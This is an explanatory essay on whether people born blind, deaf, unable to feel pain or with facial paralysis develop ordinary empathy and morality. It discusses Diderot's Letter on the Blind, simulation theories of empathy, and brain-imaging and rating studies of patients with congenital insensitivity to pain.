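# Moral and social development in people with atypical embodiment

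## The conditions, and the terms used to study them

Atypical embodiment means being born without a sense, feeling or movement that most people have, or with an altered form of one. Some people are born blind or deaf, and a very few are born unable to feel pain or to move their faces. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers study these conditions partly because they bear on the old question of where morality comes from. Would a person who never felt pain, saw a face or smiled come to care about others in the ordinary way? The French philosopher Denis Diderot raised a version of this question about blind people in 1749.

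Many theories of moral development give the body a large role. An infant encounters other people through bodily channels, the routes by which the body delivers information or reward to the brain. These include sight, hearing, touch, pain and feedback from the moving face. According to the simulation account, people understand what others feel or do by re-creating it in their own sensory, emotional or motor systems. If that is right, someone who has never had a particular feeling has nothing to re-create it from, and should show some gap in understanding it in others.

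### Four conditions

Congenital blindness can be ocular, with the fault in the eye or the optic nerve, or cerebral, with the fault further back, in the brain. *Towards population screening for Cerebral Visual Impairment* defines the cerebral form as a real visual dysfunction that no disorder of the eye or of the front part of the visual pathway can explain. In *The epidemiology of blindness in children*, Gilbert, Bowman and Malik (2018) put the number of blind children worldwide at 1.14 million in 2015, down from 1.5 million in 1990. They name cerebral impairment as the leading cause in rich countries, while cataract and scarring of the cornea matter more in poor ones. Clayton (2021), in *Temporal trends in the epidemiology of childhood severe visual impairment and blindness*, reports that about 5.65 children in 10,000 in the UK become blind or severely visually impaired by the age of 16,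 and that new cases are far more frequent in infancy than at any later age. A child whose eyes alone are affected can still hear, feel touch and pain, and move their face. Most blind children in rich countries have more than their eyes affected, which makes research harder.

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a group of rare inherited conditions in which a person has never felt physical pain, or hardly any, because the nerve cells that detect damage to the body (nociceptors) either fail to develop or do not work. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* estimates a prevalence of one in a million, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the UK. Infants with these conditions may bite off their fingertips or the tip of the tongue, and older children and adults may walk on broken bones and ruin their joints. Touch, vibration and the sense of where one's limbs are usually remain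 normal.

The effects of congenital insensitivity to pain depend greatly on which gene is responsible. In people with faults in SCN9A, which encodes a sodium channel that nociceptors use to fire, Human Disease Genes' *Clinical characteristics* describes normal touch, warmth, cold, tickle and pressure, normal intelligence, no sense of smell, and painless labour. People with faults in NTRK1 also cannot sweat, and a majority have an intellectual disability; hyperactivity and impulsivity are common in the children. *Genetic landscape of congenital insensitivity to pain* (Lischka, Eggermann and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 78 patients from 73 families, likewise reports no intellectual disability in the SCN9A group and a variable degree of it in the NTRK1 group. The SCN9A cases therefore have far fewer confounding factors in studies of empathy.

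Insensitivity to pain belongs with a wider family, the hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies, in which the sensory nerves fail along with, in some types, the nerves that run sweating, blood pressure and digestion. More than 20 genes can cause a disorder somewhere in this family. The older classification into five types, which Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin set out in *Congenital insensitivity to pain* (2003), is still useful for seeing who has lost what:

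| Type | When it begins | What goes besides pain |
|---|---|---|
| I | Usually the teens to the thirties | Temperature, and often touch, mostly in the feet and legs |
| II | Infancy | Fine touch and pressure |
| III (familial dysautonomia) | Infancy | Temperature, tears, control of blood pressure |
| IV (the NTRK1 condition) | Infancy | Temperature, sweating, usually some intellectual ability |
| V | Childhood | Temperature; touch remains |

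People with type I hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy grow up feeling pain, so studying them cannot show how a child develops without it. Type III occurs mostly in people of Eastern European Jewish descent. *Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies* (Axelrod and Gold-von Simson, 2007) gives its incidence in this group as one in 3,600 births.

Nagasako and colleagues also distinguish more clearly than older papers between the sensory part of pain (where it is, how strong it is, and whether it is sharp or dull) and the affective part (that it is awful and must stop). Damage to the nerves in the limbs removes both. In congenital indifference to pain, the person detects the stimulus but does not much mind it. The best-documented case they found was a five-year-old girl with normal nerves who grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick or hot water, but tolerated the same stimulus when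 it was prolonged or repeated. Many people whom earlier doctors labelled indifferent probably had a neuropathy that the methods of the time could not detect.

People with Möbius syndrome are born with a partly or wholly paralysed face. Webb, Manoli and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for the evaluation of patients with congenital facial weakness*, give the agreed definition: facial weakness that does not progress, together with a limited ability to turn one or both eyes outward. The cause is unknown in most cases, though exposure in the womb to the drug misoprostol accounts for some. Italian figures suggest that about three people in a million have the syndrome. The paralysis can be mild or one-sided, but 92% of the 149 people in *Systematic phenotype and genotype characterization of Moebius syndrome* had it on both sides. Some people have malformed limbs or hearing loss, and many have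 trouble speaking because their lips do not close properly. Most have normal intelligence, according to MedlinePlus' *Moebius syndrome*. Earlier studies reported a link with autism, but recent ones question it. Autism is hard to diagnose in people with Möbius syndrome because clinicians look for it partly in eye contact and speech, and the paralysis affects both. *Identification of a novel variant p.Gly215Arg in the CHN1 gene* cites estimates of 0–5% for autistic-like behaviour and 9–15% for mild intellectual disability.

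Congenital deafness is far more common than the other conditions. *Predictors of Early Language Outcomes in Children with Connexin 26 Hearing Loss* reports that between one and two babies in every 1,000 in high-income countries have a significant hearing loss in both ears. Up to 80% of cases are genetic, and roughly two thirds of the children have no other obvious physical condition. Deaf children are a useful comparison group because there are many of them and a large share have a typical brain and every other sense. Their early access to language varies. A deaf child of signing parents has a full language from the start, while one whose hearing parents do not sign may get it years late.

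### Innate reward and learned value

An innate reward is a signal that reinforces behaviour without having been learned. A crying newborn settles when someone picks her up, and nobody had to teach her to like it. The sound of her father's key in the front door means nothing to her at first. After a few hundred evenings of hearing it just before she is picked up, she brightens at the sound, because it has gained a learned value from the holding that follows.

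Pain is also innately punishing and relief innately rewarding, so a child needs no lesson to dislike a burnt finger or to like cold water on it. A child with congenital insensitivity to pain gets neither signal. She can usually still feel a hug, so she keeps one of the strongest innate rewards that tie a child to other people. This is much less certain in type II neuropathy, where touch is also lost. A blind baby misses whatever reward there is in seeing a smiling face but can still hear a voice and feel being held. Each condition therefore removes some innate rewards and leaves others, and anyone who claims that moral values grow out of innate reward has to say which rewards they mean.

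### What "caring about others" covers

The word "empathy" covers at least three abilities. Suppose a friend shuts her fingers in a car door. Cognitive empathy is knowing that she is in pain. Affective empathy is responding with a feeling like hers, such as a wince or a lurch in the stomach. Empathic concern is caring about her and wanting to get ice, whether or not you share the feeling. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and predict what they will do, overlaps heavily with cognitive empathy.

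Understanding another person's feelings, sharing them and being moved to help usually occur together, but not always. A con man can read his victim's feelings very well without caring about her. An experienced nurse may no longer wince at a patient's pain but still come quickly to help. Some onlookers have so much affective empathy that they get upset at the sight of blood and leave without helping.

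In studies of people who have never felt pain, it is essential to separate knowing that someone else is hurt, wincing at it, and helping. Such a person might know that someone who caught a hand in a car door is in pain, and fetch ice without wincing. Researchers who recorded only whether she winced would conclude that she lacks empathy, while those who recorded only whether she helped would find nothing unusual. Some of the apparent disagreement in this field arises because studies measure different responses.

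Moral judgement and moral conduct can also differ. A man may say that a shopper should return a £20 note that a cashier handed over by mistake, then keep the money when it happens to him a week later. Conversely, a toddler may give a crying sibling her own blanket long before she can state any rule about it. Researchers can collect judgements with short stories and questionnaires, even by telephone from people in several countries. They have to observe conduct directly, which is slow and expensive, and barely practical for a condition that affects one person in a million. This is one reason to be careful with claims that a group shows "normal morality", which often mean only that its members gave normal answers to questions about morality.

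### Natural experiments and their weak points

Because researchers cannot ethically deprive an infant of sight or the sense of pain to study the effect on her conscience, they can instead use natural experiments. These compare people who lack a sense because of genes or accidents of development with others who are similar in age, sex and schooling. If even one person who has never felt pain shows ordinary concern for others, then feeling pain is not necessary for ordinary concern. But if concern is missing, the missing sense is only one possible cause, since the same gene, illness or childhood may have changed other things as well.

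Lischka and colleagues note that knowledge of the pain-loss disorders rests mostly on single case reports and small series. By the standard calculation, a study comparing twelve people who cannot feel pain with twelve who can has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average member of one group below roughly 88% of the other. A study of that size would often miss a smaller deficit that still matters in daily life, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is no difference.

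Blind children often have other impairments. In Clayton's UK data for 2015, 84% of the blind and severely visually impaired children had another significant impairment or disorder, and cerebral impairment contributed to 61% of cases. Teoh, Solebo and colleagues (2021), in *Visual impairment, severe visual impairment, and blindness in children in Britain (BCVIS2)*, also counted milder visual loss and found other significant conditions in 72% of 778 children. The overview *Cerebral visual impairment* reports that this form of impairment is common among children with cerebral palsy, intellectual disability or autism. Any of these could affect how a child understands other people, independently of blindness. Researchers therefore usually study only children whose impairment lies in the eye and who have no other diagnosis. On the UK figures, that leaves roughly one child in 11,000, and the findings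 describe a healthier group than blind children as a whole.

People classed as blind or insensitive to pain may still have some sight or pain sensation. The UK studies count a child as severely impaired or blind if her better eye sees less at six metres than a typical eye sees at sixty, and a child just past that threshold may still make out a face held close to hers. Many of the patients in the genetic study by Lischka and colleagues had reduced pain perception rather than none, including some with SCN9A variants. GeneReviews describes one family, with a fault in another gene, whose members did not feel most injuries but did feel headaches, lower back pain and childbirth. It also reports that some children have been wrongly judged insensitive because the test stimulus did not hurt enough. A faint or occasional signal might be enough for development. A person who cannot feel a fracture can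 also still be lonely, frightened or bereaved, and can draw on those experiences when she sees someone else in distress.

Upbringing also differs, and it can bias results in either direction. A child who does not notice burns needs constant watching, and her parents have to explain in words what other children learn from a hot stove. She may therefore get more explicit teaching about injury than her friends, which could hide a real dependence of moral development on pain. Her family may also have to deal with the authorities, because GeneReviews reports that doctors and others suspect a significant number of these parents of abuse. Blind children may spend more time at home. *Exploring the characteristics of the sibling relationship in vision impairment* includes a Turkish case study of six families in which sighted brothers and sisters took on excessive caregiving and the siblings' shared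 activities took place mostly in the house. Six families are too few to generalise from, but a child who is always looked after gets less practice at looking after others. Special schools can also narrow a child's circle of friends.

Stigma is the larger problem with Möbius syndrome. According to Facial Palsy UK's *Moebius syndrome*, strangers sometimes take a still face as a sign of unfriendliness or low intelligence. If a person with the syndrome is shy or awkward in company, the cause might be the lack of feedback from her own face, as the simulation account would suggest, or years of other people's reactions to her. Researchers cannot separate these causes with a questionnaire given once in adulthood.

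The largest limit of these studies, across all four conditions, is that nearly everyone in them grew up among people who cared for them and talked or signed to them. A girl who cannot feel pain sees her brother cry when he falls, hears her mother say that it hurts, and is scolded if she pushed him. A blind boy hears the crying and the scolding. Even deaf children who came late to language mostly had families who fed and comforted them. So when a study finds that a child does well without one bodily channel, the result holds for a human child who has several other channels and a family working, often harder than usual, to bring her up.

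## Four ways a moral value could depend on a bodily channel

### Diderot's suspicion

In his 1749 *Letter on the Blind*, Diderot wrote that he suspected blind people in general of inhumanity. He had visited a man born blind in Puiseaux, south of Paris, and asked him about vice and virtue, because he had never doubted that the state of our senses has a great influence on our morals. The visit was unusual, since philosophers of the time mostly argued about hypothetical blind people, according to The Public Domain Review's *Seeking Enlightenment*.

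The man hated theft. Diderot attributed this to how easily others could rob him without his noticing and, perhaps even more, to how easily they would notice if he robbed them. The man also saw little point in modesty, and would hardly have understood the purpose of clothes except as protection from the weather. Diderot himself inferred that, of all the outward signs that awaken pity, only spoken complaints and cries reach the blind. He asked what difference there could be, for a blind man, between someone urinating and someone bleeding in silence.

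He supported this by arguing that sighted people also stop feeling compassion when the sufferer is far away or very small. Without the fear of punishment, he thought, many people would find it easier to kill a man who looked no bigger than a swallow than to slaughter an ox with their own hands. He also noted that we pity a suffering horse but crush an ant without a qualm. He concluded that our virtues depend on how we sense things, so a deaf person's morality would differ from a blind person's, and a being with one more sense than we have would find our morality imperfect.

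That last remark helps explain why some scholars treat the Letter as a defence of blind people. According to the University of Oxford's *Blindness and Enlightenment*, which introduces a study and translation by Kate Tunstall, the Letter contradicts the assumption that moral insight depends on seeing. Hirschmann (2020), in *Diderot's Letter on the Blind as Disability Political Theory*, credits Diderot with recording what blind people said about their own lives, but adds that he did not unambiguously champion disabled people. The passage on inhumanity is hard to reconcile with the Oxford reading, because there he ties compassion closely to sight. He does deny that sighted people have the complete and final version of morality, and that was probably the point he cared about most.

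Diderot draws a conclusion about empathic concern from the example of the silent man, but the example only shows a failure to detect distress. A blind person who does not know that a man is bleeding is no more cruel than a sighted person in the next room. A fair test of a blind woman's humanity would be what she does once somebody tells her about the blood, and Diderot describes no such case.

The comparison with distance is better, because the killer in it knows what he is doing. Ginzburg (1994), in *Killing a Chinese Mandarin*, traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that suffering arouses pity when it is close at hand. He also discusses a dialogue in which Diderot suggested that a murderer who escapes to China, and can no longer see the corpse, may feel less guilt. The French writer Chateaubriand was indignant. He imagined being able to kill a stranger in China merely by wishing it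 and inherit his fortune without anyone finding out. He reported that his conscience objected however much he softened the case. Neither man tested his claim by observing people, and Chateaubriand had an obvious interest in looking good. But both could be right, since pity may fade with distance while the judgement that killing is wrong does not change.

### Mélanie de Salignac's reply

Some 33 years after the Letter, Diderot wrote an Addition to it, a list of observations offered as proof or refutation of what he had said. The longest concerns Mélanie de Salignac, a young blind woman whom he knew from 1760 until she died in 1763. She had not forgiven him for writing that blind people must be cruel because the signs of suffering do not reach them. "And do you think you hear a complaint as I do?" she asked him. She added that some unhappy people know how to suffer without complaining, and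 that she believed she would soon find them out and pity them all the more.

In her reply, she agreed with Diderot that pity needs some sign of suffering to set it off, but disputed that only sight can pick up the quiet signs. She also disagreed with the man from Puiseaux about modesty, which she felt very strongly. She told Diderot that this came from her mother, who had repeatedly said that the sight of certain parts of the body was an invitation to vice. If two blind people can differ this much, there is no single "morality of the blind" about modesty. She had learned from her mother's words a value that Diderot expected people to acquire only through sight.

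The portrait is thin evidence about concern for others. Diderot wrote it about twenty years after Salignac's death, with her mother dictating details he had missed, and he plainly adored her. Salignac's remark about silent sufferers was a prediction about herself. He does report one telling example of her conduct. When her parents lost their money, her geometry and music teachers begged to keep teaching her for free, and she worried that they were not rich and needed all their time. She also said that she had many reasons to be good, since people would lose interest in her if she were not. A blind person who relies on others' goodwill may have a motive for kindness that a sighted person lacks.

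It is also uncertain whether she was blind from birth. Diderot says she lost her sight almost at birth. A newspaper letter of January 1763, partly reproduced by CDSS (the Country Dance and Song Society), says she lost it at two, after her mother, on advice, put pigeon's blood on her eyes to protect them from smallpox. The letter also gives her age as seventeen, while Diderot says she died that same year at twenty-two, so at least one account contains mistakes. The two-year difference matters because some theories hold that a sense contributes to moral development in infancy and that we can manage without it afterwards.

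### The four claims

Diderot's sentence about virtue depending on the senses could mean several things. Let the channel be any bodily channel, and the value any moral ability or disposition, such as pity for people in pain. Then "the value depends on the channel" can express any of these claims:

| Claim | What it asserts | Prediction for someone who never has the channel | What would refute it |
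|---|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity | A person has the value only while the channel works | The value is absent | One person without the channel who has the value |
| Early necessity | The value forms only if the channel works during a certain period of childhood; after that the person can lose the channel and keep the value | The value is absent | One person who lacked the channel throughout that period and has the value |
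| Partial contribution | The value forms without the channel, but more slowly or less precisely | The value is present, with a delay or a gap | Studies large enough to detect any gap that matters, in children as well as adults, that find none |
| Redundancy | Several channels can each do the work | The value is present and ordinary, so long as another of the channels works | A lasting gap in people whose other channels work, or an ordinary value in people who lack all of them |

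Strict necessity and early necessity both imply that a person who has lacked the channel from birth will lack the value. One clear counterexample therefore refutes both, but if the value is missing, the case cannot show which of them is true. Only people who lose or gain the channel later can help distinguish them. If compassion strictly required sight, a woman who went blind at forty would lose her compassion, which nobody who has met such a person is likely to believe. Under early necessity she would keep it, but a man who first sees at twenty, after an operation, would never acquire it. Diderot's argument from distance is an argument for strict necessity, or something close to it, because the people in it who stop feeling pity have been able to see all their lives. Salignac's case, taken at face value, counts against strict necessity. If she did see until she was two, it leaves room for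 a version of early necessity in which sight matters only in the first two years.

Partial contribution is the hardest of the four to refute. A single case cannot refute it, because nobody knows how compassionate that person would have been with the missing sense. A study can only rule out differences between groups above a certain size, and with a dozen people in each group that size is large. If blind children came to understand other people's feelings a year late but caught up by the age of eight, researchers who tested only adults would find no difference. They would be right to reject both kinds of necessity, but would not learn whether sight speeds up this development.

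If someone lacks one channel but has the ordinary value, either the channels are redundant or the value doesn't depend on them at all. To tell these apart, researchers need people who lack several channels at once, who are rarer still and often have other impairments as well. Redundancy predicts a drop when the last channel is lost, while independence predicts none. A subtler test is whether people rely more on the channels that remain. If hearing takes over from sight in a blind child, a hearing loss should set her back further than it would a sighted child.

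All four claims also lack a definite meaning until the value is specified. For example, feeling pain might be necessary for wincing at a stranger's injury but make no difference to whether a person calls an ambulance.

### What the simulation account needs

Preston and de Waal (2001), in *Empathy*, generalise the simulation account into what they call the perception-action model. Suppose a boy sees his sister fall off her bicycle. When he attends to her, her state activates his own representations of that state, of the situation and of her. A representation here is a pattern of brain activity that occurs reliably in response to a given thing. These patterns prime or set off the associated responses, such as a faster heartbeat, a wince or a step towards her, unless something inhibits them. The process is automatic, by which they mean that it takes no conscious effort. Preston and de Waal define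 perception loosely, so remembering the fall or hearing about it at dinner can start the same process.

The conditions in this field break that chain at different points. A blind boy loses one of the inputs, but if he has felt pain himself, his representation of it is as good as anyone's. A boy with congenital insensitivity to pain sees and hears his sister normally, but his representation of what she feels is missing or meagre. A boy with Möbius syndrome has the inputs and the representations but loses part of the output, because his face does not move. In the general model, output is the last step, so paralysis should not stop him from understanding her. Some narrower versions of the simulation account say that we copy another person's expression and then work out the feeling from our own face. In those versions, facial movement comes before understanding, so paralysis should seriously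 impair his understanding of what she feels.

Pain is the most important test of Preston and de Waal's model. They do not commit themselves to the view that a representation of pain can come only from one's own nociceptors, which would mean that people must have felt pain, at least in childhood, to share another's. On their account, representations grow out of inborn biases in brain development as well as experience. They list past experience of the same kind of distress as one of five things that increase empathy, along with familiarity, similarity, teaching, and the strength of the signal. So in the general model, having felt pain makes a partial contribution to sharing another's pain. A person who has never felt pain should respond to it more faintly or less exactly than other people do, but need not be indifferent to it.

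The animal experiments they review fit this weaker claim. In Russell Church's 1959 experiment, rats that had never received an electric shock still pressed a lever less when another rat was being shocked, though the effect soon wore off. Rats that had been shocked before reacted more, and those that had received their shocks at the same moment as the other rat reacted most. That last result also fits a simpler explanation, that an animal learns to treat another's distress as a sign that it will be hurt too. The rats that had never been shocked had presumably felt other pain, so the experiment shows that they did not need to have felt the pain of a shock, but it cannot show how a rat that had never felt any pain would react.

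Jules Masserman and colleagues (1964) trained rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, then made the chain with the larger reward also shock another monkey in view. Two thirds came to prefer the other chain, which gave half as much food. One of the rest stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they had been shocked themselves, if they knew the other monkey, and if they could see it suffer rather than only hear it. But these monkeys had all their senses, so we can't infer from the greater effect of sight how a monkey blind from birth would behave, since it would have had a lifetime of practice at listening.

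Preston and de Waal's model is loose enough to be hard to test. Its definition of perception includes imagination and association, and it allows representations to be partly inborn, so it could accommodate almost any sign of empathy in a person who has never felt pain. Evidence against it would have to show that experience made no difference on any measure, including both quick bodily reactions and considered answers to a questionnaire. The stronger reading is much easier to test, since one person who shared others' pain without ever having felt any would refute it.

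### An illustration with three channels

An example with invented numbers shows how partial contribution and redundancy can both be true. Suppose a child comes to care about other people's distress by taking in a hundred episodes of it. In each episode, she has a 0.6 chance of perceiving the distress through the other person's face, 0.5 through their voice and 0.3 through their touch, all independent of one another. An episode counts toward the hundred if she perceives the distress through at least one of these channels.

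An episode counts unless every channel fails. With all three channels open, the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.14, so 86% of episodes count. If the child cannot see faces, the chance that the other two both fail is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, so 65% count. The average number of episodes she needs is a hundred divided by the share that count.

| Channels open | Episodes that count | Episodes needed for 100 that count |
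|---|---|---|
| Face, voice and touch | 86% | About 116 |
| Voice and touch | 65% | About 154 |
| Touch only | 30% | About 333 |
| None | 0% | She never gets there |

The face is the strongest of the three channels, yet losing it lowers the share of episodes that get through by only 21 percentage points, because another channel also works in most of the episodes where the face does. If the child meets four episodes a week, a hundred will have gotten through after about 38 weeks instead of 29. A researcher would find a gap if she were tested at eight months, but not at five years.

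A blind child might not be late. If she listened more closely than sighted children do, and the voice got through 80% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of every channel failing would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the same as for sighted children. Salignac claimed roughly this for herself when she told Diderot that he did not hear a complaint as she did. Parents who say aloud that someone is sad would have a similar effect.

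Other changes to the example make the outcome worse for the child without the facial channel. If the ability can form only during the first 130 episodes, a child with all three channels collects about 112 that count, which is enough. The child without the facial channel collects about 85 and never develops the ability, rather than developing it late. Redundancy combined with early necessity can therefore be as harmful as strict necessity.

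The assumption of independence also makes the arithmetic too optimistic. Some distress is perceptible through only one sense, as when someone cries quietly across the room and only their face shows it. A child who cannot see will miss that kind however many years go by, even if she notices a healthy share of episodes overall. Preston and de Waal cite a real case like this, which de Waal reported from a zoo. A deaf chimpanzee took an intense interest in her infants but lost one after another, because she could not hear their soft distress calls and so did not correct herself when she sat on them or held them the wrong way round. This is a single anecdote, but it is closer to Diderot's silent man than anything Diderot reported from Puiseaux, and in this animal only the signal was missing.

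The model also assumes that there is someone to interact with. Preston and de Waal describe monkeys reared in isolation that were poor at sending and reading emotional expressions when they later met ordinary monkeys. The isolated monkeys still had their senses, but they had few or no episodes to take in, so even a high share of those episodes would have amounted to little or nothing.

Losing one channel, then, may do no more than delay a child, but we can't infer from that what losing all of them would do. In this example, after the face is lost, losing the voice takes away another 35 points and losing touch takes away the remaining 30, so each later loss does more damage than the first. Someone who studied only children missing one channel and found a nine-week delay would badly underestimate the effect of missing three. Even the zero in the bottom row assumes that distress can reach the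 child only by these three routes, and there is a fourth if somebody can tell her about it in words she understands.

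## Empathy for pain and touch in people who do not feel them

People born unable to feel pain still hear about it all their lives, from friends with toothache and doctors who ask where it hurts. Because they lack only the feeling itself, they are the most direct test of the simulation account of empathy. They also test Preston and de Waal's looser model, which predicts only a fainter or less exact response to others' pain.

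In Andrew Miller's 1997 novel *Ingenious Pain*, a man born unable to feel pain becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris, has studied whether real people with this condition also lack empathy.

### Judging pain from words, faces and accidents

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared patients with congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. The participants ranged from adolescents to the middle-aged. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post that describes the study's methods, there were twelve patients and a large control group. The patients were born with a severe loss of pain sensation over the whole body. When the researchers tested their limbs and faces with long pinpricks, strong pressure, pinching, and temperatures of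 0 °C and 50 °C, none of them showed discomfort, grimaced or pulled away.

The participants judged other people's pain from three kinds of evidence. In a questionnaire, they rated from 1 to 10 how much events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt, once for themselves and once for another person. They also watched video clips of accidents, in which a skateboarder fell on his back, a woman fell forward on a treadmill and a gymnast dropped from the horizontal bar. Nobody in the clips visibly or audibly reacted to pain, so the participants had to judge from the accident alone. In a separate test, they judged pain from facial expressions.

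Finally, they filled in the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, which measures how strongly a person tends to feel what others feel. This is close to affective empathy, though the scale covers emotions in general, not just pain.

| Task | What the participant had to go on | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Described events | A sentence | No difference in ratings of others' pain |
| Pained faces | The other person's expression | Very similar |
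| Accident clips | The accident, with no cry or grimace | Lower and more variable ratings, weaker unpleasant emotion |
| Emotional empathy scale | Their own everyday reactions | No difference |

The patients knew which events hurt and recognised pain in a face about as readily as anyone else, but they underestimated the pain of an injury when the injured person gave no sign of it. Suppose a woman with the condition sees her brother slip on ice and land on his wrist. If he groans, she will probably judge his pain much as a friend would. If he gets up and says nothing, she may think that little has happened, while the friend may still wince because she remembers a fall of her own. Diderot thought that blind people would miss the pain of a man who suffers in silence, and these patients may miss it even though they can see him.

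The same people gave normal ratings to described accidents and low ratings to filmed ones. Danziger and colleagues describe the knowledge behind the verbal ratings as semantic, meaning general knowledge that people can pick up from conversation. Most people have heard that drilling a tooth without an anaesthetic is agony. But someone watching a particular fall from a horizontal bar has to estimate how much it hurts, and people who have felt pain from a fall can draw on that experience. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone cannot confirm it.

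The patients also differed a great deal from one another. Those who scored higher on the emotional empathy scale recognised more pain in both faces and accidents, and the relation was strong. Danziger and colleagues found no such relation in the control group. They concluded that people can perceive others' pain and feel empathy for it without a normal experience of pain themselves. But people without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain, they added, especially when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

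The groups probably differ because people who feel pain can tell from memory that a sprained ankle hurts, without needing much empathy. Someone without that memory has to take an interest in what the other person is going through, and people vary in how much they do that. The difference between the groups also counts against the explanation that some people simply give high answers to every question, since this habit should have produced the same correlation in the controls.

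Twelve patients are very few for a claim about correlations. If a study finds a correlation of 0.7 in twelve people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. A correlation can also be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups do not really differ. The empathy scale relies on self-report, and people whom others suspect of coldness have a motive to report warmth. The lower ratings for the accident clips are harder to attribute to such problems, because they match the prediction of Preston and de Waal's model and the patients had no obvious reason to give them.

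### What the brain scans showed

In many brain-scanning studies, two regions respond both when a person is in pain and when she sees someone else in pain. They are the anterior insula, the front part of a fold deep in the side of the brain, and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other. Supporters of the simulation account took this overlap as a sign that the observer's brain reproduces her own experience of pain. If so, these regions should not respond to other people's pain in someone who has never felt pain.

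Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports a sample of thirteen patients and thirteen healthy controls. The participants looked at pictures of body parts being injured, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears, and of faces contorted in pain. The researchers asked them to imagine what the person in the picture was feeling, according to *I feel your pain* (Medical Xpress, 2009).

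Both regions responded in the patients as well as in the controls. Danziger's team had expected a huge difference, but "we saw the contrary," he said in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. He concluded that this activity is not an automatic re-run of the observer's own pain. He did not rule out a re-run elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, a region important for emotion that the scanner could not measure because of interference from nearby bone.

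However, the patients' visual areas responded less strongly to the pictures than the controls' did, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of weaker emotional arousal. Physical arousal rose with activity in the insula and mid-cingulate in the controls but not in the patients. These results agree with the weaker unpleasant emotion that patients reported in 2006. Someone who has never felt pain may recognise that the finger in the shears hurts, and find it disturbing, without having the usual physical reaction.

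The third difference was in regions along the midline of the brain that people use when they take another person's perspective. The patients with higher empathy scores had more activity there, while in the controls the scores had little relation to activity. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, lists these regions as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the anterior cingulate, and for pictures of pained faces a region further back in the cingulate.

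Danziger's team interpreted this as compensation, in which patients have to work out what an injured person is going through because they lack the partly reflexive response of people who feel pain. They may draw on kinds of suffering they do know, such as grief or being left out. "It's far from automatic," Danziger told Science News. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who was not involved, suggested that the same regions might explain how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can feel for a dog with a hurt tail. If he is right, the patients use an ordinary ability more than other people do.

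Like the earlier correlation, the midline result comes from a small sample, in this case thirteen people. Because the condition is so rare, some of them may also have taken part in the 2006 study, in which case the two studies would not be fully independent. The correlation also does not show that midline activity produces the understanding. More empathic patients might simply think longer about the person in the picture, and the midline activity might be a by-product of that.

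### Do these regions encode pain at all?

The scans could also mean that the insula and mid-cingulate respond to anything that grabs attention, whether or not it hurts. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* by scanning people who do not feel pain while pricking them. The "pain matrix" is the set of brain regions that reliably respond when something painful happens to a person, including the insula, parts of the cingulate and the thalamus. Some researchers have proposed using its activity as a marker of pain in medicine and in court.

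The study compared two pain-free participants, who had SCN9A mutations that leave touch intact, with four controls of similar age. Each participant received 24 one-second pricks on the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide, and rated the strength of the sensation and the pain separately from 0 to 10. Both groups rated the strength similarly, at 4.6 for the pain-free participants and 4.4 for the controls. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free participants felt none. The pain matrix still responded normally in both pain-free participants, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the whole network or in any of its main parts.

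Comparing two people with four is likely to detect only a group difference of more than three standard deviations, so finding no difference is almost no evidence that the groups are alike. The response of the regions in both people is more informative, because neither felt any pain. Activity in these regions therefore does not by itself prove that someone is in pain.

Tor Wager, a neuroscientist then at the University of Colorado, objected to the study's design in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*. He said that the researchers had not isolated the pain-related activity in the controls, and so could not measure how the patients differed. They should have made the stimulus gradually more painful for the controls and compared the resulting change with the change in the pain-free pair. Wager accepts that the regions may not be specific to pain, but he thinks that certain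 patterns of activity within them are. If he is right, the network may contain a pain signal that Salomons and colleagues did not look for. But activity in the insula alone would still not show that an observer feels something like another person's pain.

Later work has mostly supported the doubts. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that many of these regions also respond to striking events that do not hurt, and that their responses depend heavily on novelty, expectation and attention. Studies of people with brain damage provide more direct evidence. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person with widespread damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain, who still felt and expressed pain, sometimes excessively. But Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Anterior insular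 cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, argue that people do need the anterior insula to perceive pain in others. If both findings hold, the anterior insula matters more for responding to someone else's pain than for feeling one's own, which is the opposite of what one would expect if empathy relied on a region that produces one's own pain.

Danziger and Salomons agree that the shared activity is not a copy of felt pain, and Danziger attributes it to the unpleasant emotional meaning of the scene. But if the regions respond to anything striking, their normal response in patients may show only that a finger in a pair of shears caught the patients' attention, not that they found the scene unpleasant. The scans therefore give no good evidence about whether patients share others' pain. The compensation reading, however, rests on the midline regions, and above all on the 2006 ratings,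 not on the insula.

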